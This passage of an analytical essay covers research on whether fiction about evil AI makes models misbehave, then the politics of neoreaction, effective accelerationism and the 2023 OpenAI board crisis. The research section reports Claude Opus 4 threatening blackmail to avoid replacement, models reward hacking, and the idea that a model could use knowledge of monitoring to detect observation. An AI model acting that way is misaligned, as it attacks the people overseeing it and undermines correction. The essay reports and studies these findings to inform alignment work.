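In the same study, general stories about kind AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, helped much less than documents about specific dangerous situations. Good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general.

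Some of the stories for these experiments came from a group called Hyperstition.

### What Anthropic found in Claude

Anthropic looked into this because of how Claude Opus 4 behaved in a fictional test. The model learned from a company's emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and it often threatened to expose him. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the source of this behavior was mainly "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation."

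Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations and did not cover situations where Claude acted on its own. They think that in those situations Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, most likely from science fiction. As evidence, they report that a Claude model behaved worse in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

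They then trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, and on stories about admirable AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Many of the stories described an AI staying calm in an awkward conversation or setting reasonable boundaries, and they weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model gets rewards for good results.

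This shows that good stories can help, but not that bad stories caused the problem, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. To test the cause directly, somebody would have to retrain a large Claude model from scratch without the science fiction.

Anthropic's researchers also wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. Training on these was far more efficient than training on the stories. Three million tokens cut the average rate of bad behaviour across three tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. Training on ten times as much text in which an AI refused to misbehave only cut it to 15 per cent. Explaining the reasons for good behaviour seems to matter more than providing a good role model.

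An earlier Anthropic experiment gives stronger evidence that descriptions of AI can shape its behaviour. Models that learned to cheat on their training tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which reviews this debate, explains that this wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the link between cheating and being bad, although the models still cheated.

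### How long the effect lasts

The AI Futures Project, which proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, has been accused of causing misalignment by writing about it. The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that pretraining has a minor influence on a model's alignment and that post-training matters much more.

Some figures from Tice and colleagues support this. They also tested OLMo 3, an ordinary open model of about the same size with fuller post-training. Though it had been given no special stories, it chose the bad option 14 per cent of the time, almost as rarely as the models trained on good examples from the start.

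*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such lessons survive in models of up to 110 billion parameters. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow a fair-minded charter, and others on text about AIs that choose the cheapest crew. They then trained all the models on examples where both rules gave the same answer. When the rules later conflicted, the charter models followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

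The researchers then repeated the practice stage, but changed 164 of the 8,192 examples to favour the cheapest crew. The charter models followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, although they still praised it in conversation. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of practice examples, reading about the charter made little difference. Some models quoted the charter in their reasoning but still picked the cheapest crew.

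This was one simple invented setting, and large laboratories may have better methods, but the result is consistent with work at OpenAI. According to Baines and colleagues, researchers there found that the effects of such documents tend to disappear when a model learns to reason, and that the documents brought no clear improvement in realistic tests. This conflicts with Anthropic's result, and the two companies' training methods differ in too many ways to say why. Anthropic has used its approach on every model released since Claude Opus 4.5.

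If 164 examples can undo 190 million tokens of encouragement, a few frightening essays are unlikely to determine how a superintelligence behaves. But *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports a concern that these experiments can't settle. Evan Hubinger, who studies alignment at Anthropic, worries that the problem could get far worse once models start to think of themselves as superhuman, because people have written much darker things about superhuman AI than about chatbots.

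### Writing less, writing more or filtering

None of this is a good reason to write less about the risks of AI. One of Turner's readers argued that warnings do no harm if stories about bad AI are harmless, and that if the stories are harmful, developers need to know, so somebody has to write about bad AI to tell them. Silence would have been better only if such stories were the sole source of danger and none had been published yet, but they were already public by 1968, when *2001* came out. Turner added a note to his essay saying that pessimists should not stop sharing their opinions, and that their silence would make little difference among trillions of other tokens.

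The experiments also depended on the warnings. Tice and colleagues generated their questions from AI safety writing, and the question about designing a successor came from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI escapes human control. They based the helpful documents on those questions. Many of the documents describe an AI that considers doing something terrible, explains what is wrong with it and decides against it, and there would have been much less to write if people had not already imagined such acts in detail.

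Accelerationists have also written some of the dark stories about AI that may corrupt models. The internet contains Land's line that nothing human makes it out of the near future and e/acc's declarations that intelligence need not stay biological, as well as Yudkowsky's essays. Claude 3 Opus could already discuss the CCRU at length in 2024, so its training data probably included text by or about the group.

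There is better evidence for writing more about good AI, but this is mainly a job for developers. Tice and colleagues used AI models to write nearly 15 million documents, more than any group of novelists could produce. Generally positive writing about AI had little effect on their small models. Anthropic had more success with stories that weren't about particular dangers, perhaps because its models were more capable or because the stories explained what the characters were thinking.

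Filtering has the worst trade-off between benefits and drawbacks. Removing text about AI helped the small models, but when they had already seen good examples throughout pretraining, it reduced bad choices after post-training only from 12 to 11 per cent. A model with no information about deceptive AI would also be of little use to researchers who want help detecting it. Tice and colleagues see a case for removing some technical material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because a model could use this information to work out when someone is watching.

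## Distrust of democratic control over technology

Even if developers learn to train AI systems reliably, somebody still has to decide what those systems may do and who may build them. In a democracy, voters have some say in these decisions through the politicians they elect. Neoreactionaries think voters should have no say in government, which would include decisions about AI. Several powerful people in the technology industry have praised or funded the movement's two main writers, Curtis Yarvin and Nick Land, though they may not accept the whole theory.

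### A country with shareholders

Yarvin set out his alternative to democracy in *Against political freedom* (2007), a post on his blog Unqualified Reservations, where he wrote as Mencius Moldbug. He called it neocameralism, after the governing philosophy of Frederick the Great of Prussia. He sees a state as a business that owns a country, with the residents as its customers. Each share has one vote, and the shareholders elect a board that hires and fires the managers.

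Yarvin expects the profit motive to make the state treat its customers well. In his example, the state gets its revenue from a property tax. Owners declare a price for their property, pay tax on that price, and must sell to anybody who offers it. If the tax is 2 per cent, someone who declares a price of $300,000 for a $500,000 house saves $4,000 a year but may have to sell the house for $200,000 less than it is worth. Owners therefore have a reason to declare an honest price. If contracts fix the tax rate, the state earns more when property prices rise, so its managers should avoid crime, broken promises and anything else that makes people want to live elsewhere.

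Residents would have personal freedoms, such as choosing their job, doctor and business partners, but no political freedom, meaning they could not influence the government. Yarvin thinks they could even say whatever they liked, because nothing they said could threaten the state.

He regards fascism and communism as offshoots of democracy, since all three claim to act for the people. He also finds it hard to imagine the First World War in a Europe where the old royal families still ruled. But the Hohenzollerns, Habsburgs and Romanovs all ruled in 1914, and they sent millions of conscripts to fight.

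The East India Company is a closer test of Yarvin's plan than Prussia. Its shareholders elected its directors, and from 1765 it controlled the taxes of Bengal. It kept collecting them through the famine of 1770, which killed millions of people. Its officials also enriched themselves so much that the company nearly went bankrupt in 1772. The shareholders in London failed to protect either the company's customers or its profits, though Yarvin could argue that a better-designed company would have protected both.

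### Voice and exit

Land took up Yarvin's plan in *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012). He borrowed his main argument against democracy from the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, who holds that a king regards the country as his property and has a reason to keep it productive, while an elected politician is only a temporary caretaker. Land adds that a government has an incentive to spend everything now, because its opponents may inherit whatever it saves. He also argues that politicians have to buy votes with public spending, so the thrifty ones lose. Land concludes that democracy consumes what productive people make and that no election can reverse this.

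He explains why voters put up with it by using Yarvin's idea of "the Cathedral", the universities, media and officials who, in this account, hold the real power and tell the public what to believe.

Governments do put off costs until after the next election, but kings also ran up debts, and Philip II of Spain defaulted four times. Hoppe's argument implies that democracies should fall behind other countries over time, yet most of the richest countries are long-standing democracies. In 2019 the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20 per cent over 25 years. Yarvin's favourite counterexamples, Singapore, Dubai and Hong Kong, are successful but not typical of places without free elections.

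Land describes his alternative to democracy with two terms from the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote in 1970 that a dissatisfied customer can complain (voice) or leave (exit). Land sums up his preference as "No voice, free exit." Many small states would compete for residents, and people who disliked one could move to another. He quotes Patri Friedman, a promoter of floating cities, who calls free exit the only universal human right.

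Hirschman was less sure that exit could replace voice. The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and then nobody effective remains to complain. Leaving a country is also much harder than changing supermarkets, and a family that would lose its jobs and friends by moving will put up with a lot of bad government first. A state can also stop people from leaving, as East Germany did when it built the Berlin Wall after some three million people had left.

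### Why exit fails for AI

In Yarvin's state, the owners would decide whether to regulate AI, and a resident who found the rules too lax would have no option but to move away. Land goes further because he thinks that capital is becoming an intelligence and that any law restraining it is an obstacle. The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) describes him as welcoming the AI boom as the "breakout" of nonhuman intelligence from democratic control.

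But exit protects people only from dangers that stay in one place. Suppose the world consists of 1,000 equal ministates, and an AI laboratory would bring its host $1 billion while causing expected damage of $50 billion, spread evenly around the world. The host's share of the damage is $50 million, so it gains $950 million by letting the laboratory in. Every other state would make the same choice, although the world loses $49 billion. Moving to another state doesn't help if the danger is a superintelligence that escapes human control. The states could sign a treaty to keep such laboratories out, but the treaty would be a form of AI regulation.

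Yarvin's and Land's theories also fit together badly. Yarvin's state looks after its residents because they bring in money, but Land expects machines to replace people as workers and buyers. If both are right, the residents will eventually be worth nothing to the shareholders and will have no vote to protect them. They couldn't count on the army either. In *Moldbug Sold Out*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes Yarvin's proposal that every government weapon should need a code to fire, so that rebels couldn't use theirs.

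A more modest argument for keeping voters away from AI is that few of them understand it and legislators react slowly. This is a good reason to let expert agencies write the detailed rules, as they do for medicines, but voters can still replace the politicians who supervise those agencies.

### Who took what from whom

Peter Thiel wrote in *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, that he no longer believed "freedom and democracy are compatible". He thought women's suffrage and the growing number of welfare recipients had made politics hopeless for libertarians. After protests, he added that nobody should lose the vote, but that he had little hope that voting would make things better. He wanted to escape politics through the internet, space travel and settlements at sea.

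In his 2012 essay, Land called the discussion in which Thiel published this a milestone, so here the influence ran from Thiel to Land. Thiel also warned against believing that technology has "a momentum or will of its own", a view close to Land's. Thiel instead described a race between politics and technology that one person's effort might decide.

In 2010 Thiel called technology an "incredible alternative to politics", because an inventor can change the world without persuading people who will never agree. *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism* (Metcalf, 2025) quotes the remark as evidence of an anti-democratic movement. The remark is good evidence of Thiel's own views, and it accurately describes one attraction of AI, since a company can use AI to change millions of people's work without asking them.

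Thiel also invested in Yarvin's software start-up, according to Daily Kos' *The Thought Leader of the Tech Bro Monarchist Fascist Movement* (2022), which draws on a report by Vox. The Nation's *The Reactionary Prophet of Silicon Valley* reports that Thiel gave $15 million to each of the 2022 Senate campaigns of Blake Masters and J. D. Vance, both of whom had cited Yarvin favourably. An investor can back a programmer without sharing his politics, and spending $30 million on elections is hard to reconcile with wanting to escape them. In Daily Friend's *What's the deal with Peter Thiel* (2026), a libertarian objects to this change from fleeing the state to using it.

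Vance is the clearest link to government. On a podcast in 2021, he mentioned Yarvin and then said that if Donald Trump returned to office, he should fire every mid-level bureaucrat, replace them with "our people" and defy the courts if they tried to stop him. These remarks were not about AI. Yarvin has since said that Vance is hardly a friend and that he can't imagine having influenced him.

They also left out most of Yarvin's theory. Alexander points out that the early Yarvin expected an elected strongman to end in disaster. Yarvin wanted an unelected ruler, a board that could remove him, and a patchwork of city-states that people could easily leave. He told his followers to avoid protests, lawsuits and even campaign contributions, and warned that right-wing populism leads to someone like Hitler. Alexander accuses him of dropping these safeguards once his ideas came close to power.

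Effective accelerationism is linked to the idea of exit, which means leaving existing states to form new ones. In *The Network State* (2022), the investor Balaji Srinivasan describes how an online community could grow into a country. *The Network State Review Part 1*, a sympathetic review published by From the New World, explains the order as "cloud first, land last", with members organising online and acquiring territory later. In a footnote to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Guillaume Verdon and his colleague call the idea exciting and imagine an archipelago of network states with different forms of government, which would compete for members and money until several good models emerged.

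That is close to Land's idea of competition among small states, but it doesn't commit e/acc to rule by a chief executive. The same text objects to central control because one corrupt person at the top can harm everyone below, which is also a strong argument against the kind of ruler Yarvin proposes. When Verdon complained about "hall monitors" in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, he meant effective altruists and AI safety advocates, not voters.

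Marc Andreessen's link to Land is just as public. Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* notes that Andreessen lists Land as a "patron saint". Andreessen's firm devoted part of a podcast, Dell, Boyle and colleagues' *Monitoring the Situation #3* (2025), to explaining who Land is. The New Yorker's *Autocracy Now!* (2025) counts Andreessen among Yarvin's fans, along with Thiel and Vance. But the list of patron saints in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* contains dozens of names, including Adam Smith and Andy Warhol, and the manifesto is favorable toward liberal democracies. Andreessen borrowed Land's idea of the techno-capital machine, but nothing in the manifesto shows that he shares Land's view of elections.

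### Where critics go beyond the evidence

Metcalf makes the much larger claim that the investors and executives around Trump share a commitment to accelerationism as a strategy for restructuring society against the public's wishes. He supports it mainly with quotations from Land, Verdon, Andreessen and Thiel and a summary of Yarvin's views, but these five men disagree about much. He also says the best explanation for cuts to federal medical research is a belief that AI could soon replace most scientists, but he quotes nobody who both made the cuts and held that belief.

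Other critics say that Elon Musk was applying Yarvin's slogan RAGE, "Retire All Government Employees", when he cut the federal workforce in 2025. The cuts clearly resemble the slogan, but Trump had signed an order in 2020 to make many civil servants easier to dismiss, and American conservatives had wanted a smaller bureaucracy for decades. Showing influence would require evidence like Vance's podcast, in which he names his source.

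Many e/acc supporters have no theory of government. The New Atlantis quotes an anonymous supporter who tells readers to "just build", whether that means a family, a start-up or a spaceship. Others are ordinary libertarians. Fortune (2023) read Andreessen's manifesto as a defence of libertarian capitalism, which does not require a monarchy. A person can oppose a particular AI law, or most AI laws, and still want voters to choose the legislators.

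Opposition to regulating technology is also much older than neoreaction. In 1996, Grateful Dead lyricist John Perry Barlow told the world's governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace. *Cyber-Libertarian Exit* (2025), a law paper, traces plans to escape government control from the mid-twentieth century through sea settlements, data havens and cryptocurrency to the network state. The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin's Cranky Yearnings* concludes that Yarvin gave the tech right permission more than new ideas. This seems plausible, since Thiel and Barlow were already looking for ways to escape government control, and few people in the industry had openly proposed abolishing elections.

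### Land on race

The later parts of Land's 2012 essay discuss race in America at length. Land is sympathetic to "human biodiversity", supporters' name for the claim that races differ genetically in intelligence and behaviour. In a 2014 post, "Hyper-Racism", he predicted that successful people would keep marrying one another until their descendants began to form something like a separate species. The Awl's *The Darkness Before the Right* treats outright racism as part of the neoreactionary movement Land joined.

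Some of Land's admirers leave this out. Spike Art Magazine complains that Tablet, a Jewish magazine, published a favourable article on him without mentioning his antisemitism. Others accept his work from the 1990s and reject what came later. That is reasonable for his theory of capital, which doesn't depend on any claim about race.

Land's views on race are harder to separate from his politics. Hoppe's argument about short-sighted politicians doesn't mention race, but Land combines it with a ranking of people. In 2013 he wrote that humanity was dividing into "autistic nerds", who alone could take part in the new economy, and everybody else. Someone who believes that most people have nothing to contribute will find it easier to deny them a vote on AI, and Land's views on race encourage that belief.

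### The argument over "technofascism"

Scholars and journalists increasingly use the word "technofascism" for the alliance between technology companies and authoritarian politics. Becca Lewis writes in *‘Headed for technofascism’* (2025) that critics were already worried about technofascism in the 1990s, before neoreaction existed.

Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Technofascism*, compares today's digital technologies and their politics with classic theories of fascism and totalitarianism, and finds that they mirror features of fascism. Such a comparison can identify a danger but can't show its origins. Durand Folco (2026), in *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme*, names neoreactionary accelerationism as one of technofascism's roots. Rosenberg (2026), in *Reactionary Bricolage*, attributes Yarvin's originality to his combination of anti-democratic theory with a view of society as a kind of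 computer.

Other accounts give philosophy a smaller role. *Digital Fascism and Digital Capitalism* emphasises the money that technology, finance and fossil fuel companies put into authoritarian politics. In their book *Muskism*, Quinn Slobodian and Ben Tarnoff study how Musk's companies work with governments. Truthout's *Musk and Silicon Valley Aren't Libertarian* quotes the writer Cory Doctorow's summary of Muskism as an attempt to "colonize and control" the state rather than leave it. If so, Land's and Yarvin's small competing states are a poor guide to what the richest people in technology are doing, because a company that depends partly on government contracts needs a large state as a customer.

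The artist Grégory Chatonsky, in *From Technofascism to Vectofascism*, calls the word "technofascism" lazy because it implies that technology is a neutral tool that fascists happened to pick up. He also complains that people apply it to everything from nuclear power stations to TikTok. His own theory is less convincing. He thinks Thiel's sentence about freedom and democracy expresses a mathematical relationship between variables, but Thiel explained it by citing the financial crisis and the voting habits of Americans since 1920.

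After critics applied the label "technofascist" to a book by Alex Karp, the chief executive of the military software company Palantir, Arslan (2026) warned against settling on a single label. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) finds Thiel's 2004 essay "The Straussian Moment" more moderate than his reputation, since it ends by advising leaders to choose peace in every close case. But it also reads the essay as saying that leaders must sometimes violate liberal ideals and hide this from the public. Whichever label is used, voters can't control actions that are hidden from them.

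The word "fascism" only partly fits the neoreactionary texts. Land and Yarvin share the fascists' contempt for equality and elections, but fascists wanted a mass movement and a powerful nation, while Land and Yarvin want hundreds of small states without mass politics. The word may better describe an actual government that uses AI to watch and punish its opponents. Maréchal (2026) argues in *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy* that policy experts who still judge each proposal separately are appeasing such a government. But a rule requiring AI companies to report accidents helps the public under almost any government, and experts who refused to judge it separately might reject it because of who proposed it.

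## How effective accelerationism spread from Twitter to investors and laboratories

Most people discovered effective accelerationism on Twitter rather than through Land's essays or Yarvin's blog. A handful of pseudonymous engineers had started it there, partly as a joke. By December 2023, well-known investors supported it, and the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, was warning a defence conference against it.

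### Late nights on Twitter Spaces

Early in the Covid pandemic, Guillaume Verdon was working on machine learning at a large technology company. According to The New Atlantis, he opened an anonymous Twitter account and began joining late-night discussions on Spaces, the site's voice chat. Many other participants also worked for large companies and stayed anonymous to avoid trouble with their employers.

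In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, the March 2023 conversation, Verdon and bayeslord described the discussions that followed. They talked about the meaning of life and made fun of effective altruists, often at three or four in the morning with 5 to 20 people present. Effective altruism was popular, so they "decided to troll them a bit". Verdon thought a friend called Zesty had come up with the name "effective accelerationism".

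Verdon announced the movement under the name Beff Jezos in May 2022. Several people replied by asking what e/acc was, and Verdon later admitted it was a bit of a "shitpost". The *Notes*, with their argument from physics, followed in July.

The founders kept their principles short and vague, which made them hard to attack. According to bayeslord, this was an accident. They were busy and didn't want to write 50,000-word rebuttals on LessWrong, so they published a few principles and hinted at the rest. They noticed only afterwards that this gave critics little to argue against. Verdon made it sound more deliberate when he called e/acc a memetic weapon, designed to change how engineers felt about their work. Perhaps they found the method by accident and kept it because it worked.

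The vagueness also let people with incompatible aims join. Verdon wanted intelligence to leave biology behind, while many others wanted cheaper energy and better medicine for humans. In an informal Twitter poll, supporters split about evenly between left and right.

Verdon also had a more personal motive. He said that talented friends had become depressed about the future after reading too much about AI risk, and that bureaucracy was crushing good engineers at big companies. He advised them to quit and start a company. Venture capitalists unsurprisingly liked this message, since they make their money by funding people who start companies.

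Two events in November 2022 helped effective accelerationism. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, disgracing its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's biggest donors. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, which brought the argument over AI development, until then mostly of interest to specialists, to the public. In March 2023, more than a thousand people, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on the most powerful models for at least six months. Effective accelerationism gave people who disliked the letter a movement to join.

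### What Andreessen already believed

In the March 2023 conversation, Marc Andreessen called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist" but wasn't sure he was fully an effective accelerationist. He thought most accelerationists, left or right, wanted to speed things up to break something, whereas he just wanted more technology and economic growth. He thought stagnation had been the main problem since the 1970s and that it also poisoned politics, because people in an economy that isn't growing can gain only at one another's expense. He asked whether this view was e/acc, and Verdon said it was.

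But Andreessen had reached this view without e/acc. It is close to the stagnation argument that Thiel and Cowen had been making for over a decade. In his essay "It's Time to Build", published in April 2020, two years before e/acc had a name, Andreessen complained that America couldn't produce enough masks or homes, and blamed inertia and a lack of will.

He knew less about Land. He said he was no expert and hadn't yet read Deleuze, but he gave a fair summary of Land's theory, including the idea that the techno-capital machine has its own goals and has enslaved mankind. He also described the modern company as a crude AI made of people and machines.

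Andreessen had also already chosen an opponent, a "priestly class of intellectuals" in San Francisco or Oxford, whom he compared to Lenin. Oxford was then a centre of effective altruism.

The Irish Times (2023) reported in September that Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator, had added "e/acc" to their profiles. The New Atlantis also names the co-founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom among those who took an interest. Adding the tag doesn't show that someone has read the *Notes*, let alone Land, but people seeking investment can see from it what an investor would like to hear.

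The heads of the leading laboratories publicly took the opposite position to e/acc. In May 2023, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement warning of the "risk of extinction from AI". That month, Sam Altman told the Senate that OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent harm. Some observers suspected that the companies wanted rules that would keep smaller rivals out. E/acc's early support in the industry came from engineers and investors, and there is little sign that the movement shaped what the laboratories' leaders did in 2023.

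### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Andreessen published his manifesto on 16 October 2023. Many readers took it as a statement of e/acc, and he encouraged that reading by listing Beff Jezos and bayeslord among his "patron saints".

The two accounts come first in the list because it is in alphabetical order by first name and the @ sign sorts before the letter A. About a third of the 56 saints are economists. Others include the physicist Richard Feynman and the Ayn Rand character John Galt. Land is the only saint from the Warwick group.

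Andreessen credits Land with the phrase "techno-capital machine". Land had written of "technocapital", but Verdon and his friends used the full phrase repeatedly in March, so Andreessen probably picked it up from them. He also reversed Land's idea, writing that the machine "serves us" and insisting that people will always be the masters of technology. Seven months earlier he had correctly explained that Land thinks the opposite, so he can hardly have misunderstood him. He seems to have liked Land's description of the machine but rejected his conclusion.

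| Idea in the manifesto | Likely source | What Andreessen did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and markets form a single machine | Land, by way of e/acc | Made the machine a servant |
| People should embrace variance | Verdon, who said this in March 2023 | Left out the physics |
| Central planners can't get the knowledge they need | Hayek | Changed very little |
| Technology is the only lasting source of growth | Growth economists such as Paul Romer | Added that everything good depends on growth |
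| More people means more ideas | The economist Julian Simon | Called for 50 billion people or more |
| Technological advances speed up later ones | Ray Kurzweil | Asked people to make sure that this continues |
| Technology must be a "violent assault" on the unknown | The Italian Futurist Filippo Marinetti's manifesto of 1909 | Replaced poetry with technology |

Most of Andreessen's argument comes from Hayek and the growth economists, and he could make it in plainer words without Land's phrase. He also leaves out the most distinctive parts of Verdon's theory, the "will of the universe" and the hope that intelligence will move into machines. Andreessen wants the human population to grow to 50 billion, so he isn't hoping for machines to replace people.

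Some of Andreessen's economics is weaker than he suggests. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2 per cent of the value their technology creates, and concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic" by a ratio of 50 to 1. Nordhaus estimated how companies and customers had shared the gains from past innovation in America. He didn't subtract harm to anyone else, so his figure can't show that the benefits of AI will exceed the damage. Nordhaus won a Nobel Prize for including climate change in models of economic growth, and he favours a carbon tax, but Andreessen treats "sustainability" as one of the slogans of a campaign against technology.

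Andreessen also says that comparative advantage guarantees high employment whatever machines can do. The principle, from the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo, is that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying some things from others, because their own time is limited. This is a good reason to expect people will still have something to sell, but it doesn't determine what they will earn. If an AI can do an hour of someone's work for ten cents, nobody has much reason to pay that person more, unless computing power is scarce or customers prefer a human.

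The part of Andreessen's plan closest to Verdon's love of energy would overheat the Earth. Andreessen wants to raise everyone to American levels of energy use and then multiply the total by 1,000. Americans use about 9 kilowatts each, so the target for 8.2 billion people is roughly 74,000 terawatts, nearly all of which would end up as heat. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so the extra heat would warm the planet by something like 30°C, even if every power station were nuclear. The plan could work only if people used most of the energy in space.

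### A longer list of enemies

Andreessen writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He describes a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology, under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "de-growth". His list of enemies also includes socialism, bureaucracy, monopolies and universities that think they know best. He doesn't name effective altruism.

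The people he groups together have little in common. Supporters of degrowth want rich economies to use less energy and material, but most researchers who worry about superintelligence favor economic growth and nuclear power, and Bostrom and Buterin want many technologies to advance faster. E/acc's founders had already blurred this difference with the word "decel", which can mean either group. The investor Joe Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, likewise presents e/acc as a response to "the degrowth and doomer movements".

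Andreessen calls techno-optimism a material philosophy rather than a political one, and denies being a utopian. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, rejects both claims. Meyer is right about politics, because Andreessen takes a political position when he names socialism and "statism" as enemies.

Other critics thought the tone would backfire. Fortune (2023) quotes the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein, who called this style of futurism "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice" and argued that its contempt for the rest of society turns people against growth. The musician Grimes had warned e/acc's founders in March that they were frightening people into demanding regulation. Andreessen's firm doesn't seem to regret the manifesto, since in January 2026 it reposted Horowitz and Andreessen (2023),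 a conversation in which the two business partners discuss it.

### Did the two movements fight over OpenAI?

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The simple explanation that spread almost immediately was that effective altruists on the board, afraid of AI, had tried and failed to stop an accelerationist. Lichtenberg (2023) described Andreessen's posts that weekend as an "I told you so" in a contest between accelerationists and doomers.

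Some facts supported the story. Helen Toner, one of the directors, had worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder with close ties to effective altruism. A few weeks earlier she had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. Another director, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was leading research on how to control superintelligence. He later recalled that when executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission.

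But the people who dismissed Altman have mostly given different reasons. Toner testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that there was "no one single cause", and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

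Sutskever had given more detail about the 52-page memo in a deposition in October 2025. He wrote it because the independent directors had asked for evidence, most likely at the request of Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora. Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He thought the dismissal had been rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience.

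OpenAI also hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI, the firm found that the decision came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that Altman's conduct didn't require the board to remove him. The review is useful evidence, but a committee of the new board commissioned it, and OpenAI published only a summary.

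Safety played a less direct part in Altman's dismissal. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) describes a public dispute in which former directors linked the dismissal to safety and the new board cited WilmerHale against them. According to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*, Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). In part of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Murati about a colleague's opinion on the safety review of a new model. He had heard this from Murati and admitted in the deposition that he hadn't checked it.

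These accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. A board responsible for keeping a powerful technology safe must be able to believe its chief executive, so directors who cared about safety had a special reason to object to being misled. But their objection was about honesty, and a director who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible could have raised it too.

OpenAI's directors weren't a united group of effective altruists. Sutskever thought Toner's article was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a board member, and had at least once supported removing her. After the board dismissed Altman, Sutskever changed sides and signed a letter asking for his return because he wanted to save the company. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, stayed on the board.

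None of this evidence shows that e/acc helped cause the crisis, but the crisis made it better known. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* observes that the phrase began to enter the mainstream after Altman's dismissal and return. People who had never heard of e/acc or effective altruism learned about both from a dramatic story in which the accelerationists won.

### Forbes names Beff Jezos

On 1 December 2023, Forbes revealed without Verdon's consent that he was Beff Jezos. Forensic experts at the University of Colorado Denver had compared recordings of the two voices for Forbes and confirmed that they matched. Forbes argued that his identity was a matter of public interest, but many people condemned the article, including some who thought his ideas might get everyone killed.

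By then the account had 67,100 followers, according to Studio Dirt. Verdon told Forbes that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and soon began giving interviews under his own name.

He had also been quietly running a start-up, Extropic. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) reports that Extropic had raised $14.1 million to build a new kind of AI hardware. Ordinary chips have to suppress the random jostling that heat causes in their circuits. Extropic wants to use this randomness to do some of the calculations that AI needs.

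Forbes had a reasonable case for publishing, because people usually want to know when a speaker has a financial interest in what he recommends. Verdon, speaking as Beff Jezos, had warned in March that his opponents might control AI by restricting who could buy chips, and said that he wanted to build "completely different substrates" that didn't depend on existing suppliers. Probably few of his listeners knew that he might make money from such hardware. This doesn't make his argument wrong, and he had held many of these views while he still worked for someone else.

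### What was new about it

In bayeslord's view, e/acc spread quickly because a lot of people already agreed with it. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* similarly describes Andreessen's manifesto as a formal version of a position already popular with executives and people posting on Twitter. Turing Church traces the mood back to the extropians, a group of technological optimists that its writer joined in the 1990s. Extropic's name recalls theirs, and their mailing lists had discussed nearly everything that excites e/acc supporters, including mind uploading, cryptocurrency and settling space.

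The New Atlantis has a good explanation of why so many people in technology who didn't work on AI wanted to join e/acc. Before 2016, the public mostly admired their industry. After that year's presidential election, people blamed it for political division, high rents and unhappy teenagers. Verdon wanted an ideology "where the engineers and builders are heroes", and e/acc offered people in technology a way to feel proud again. Mother Jones describes e/acc's fans as believing that faster profit-driven innovation is a moral good, a belief that probably appeals to people who invest in such innovation for a living.

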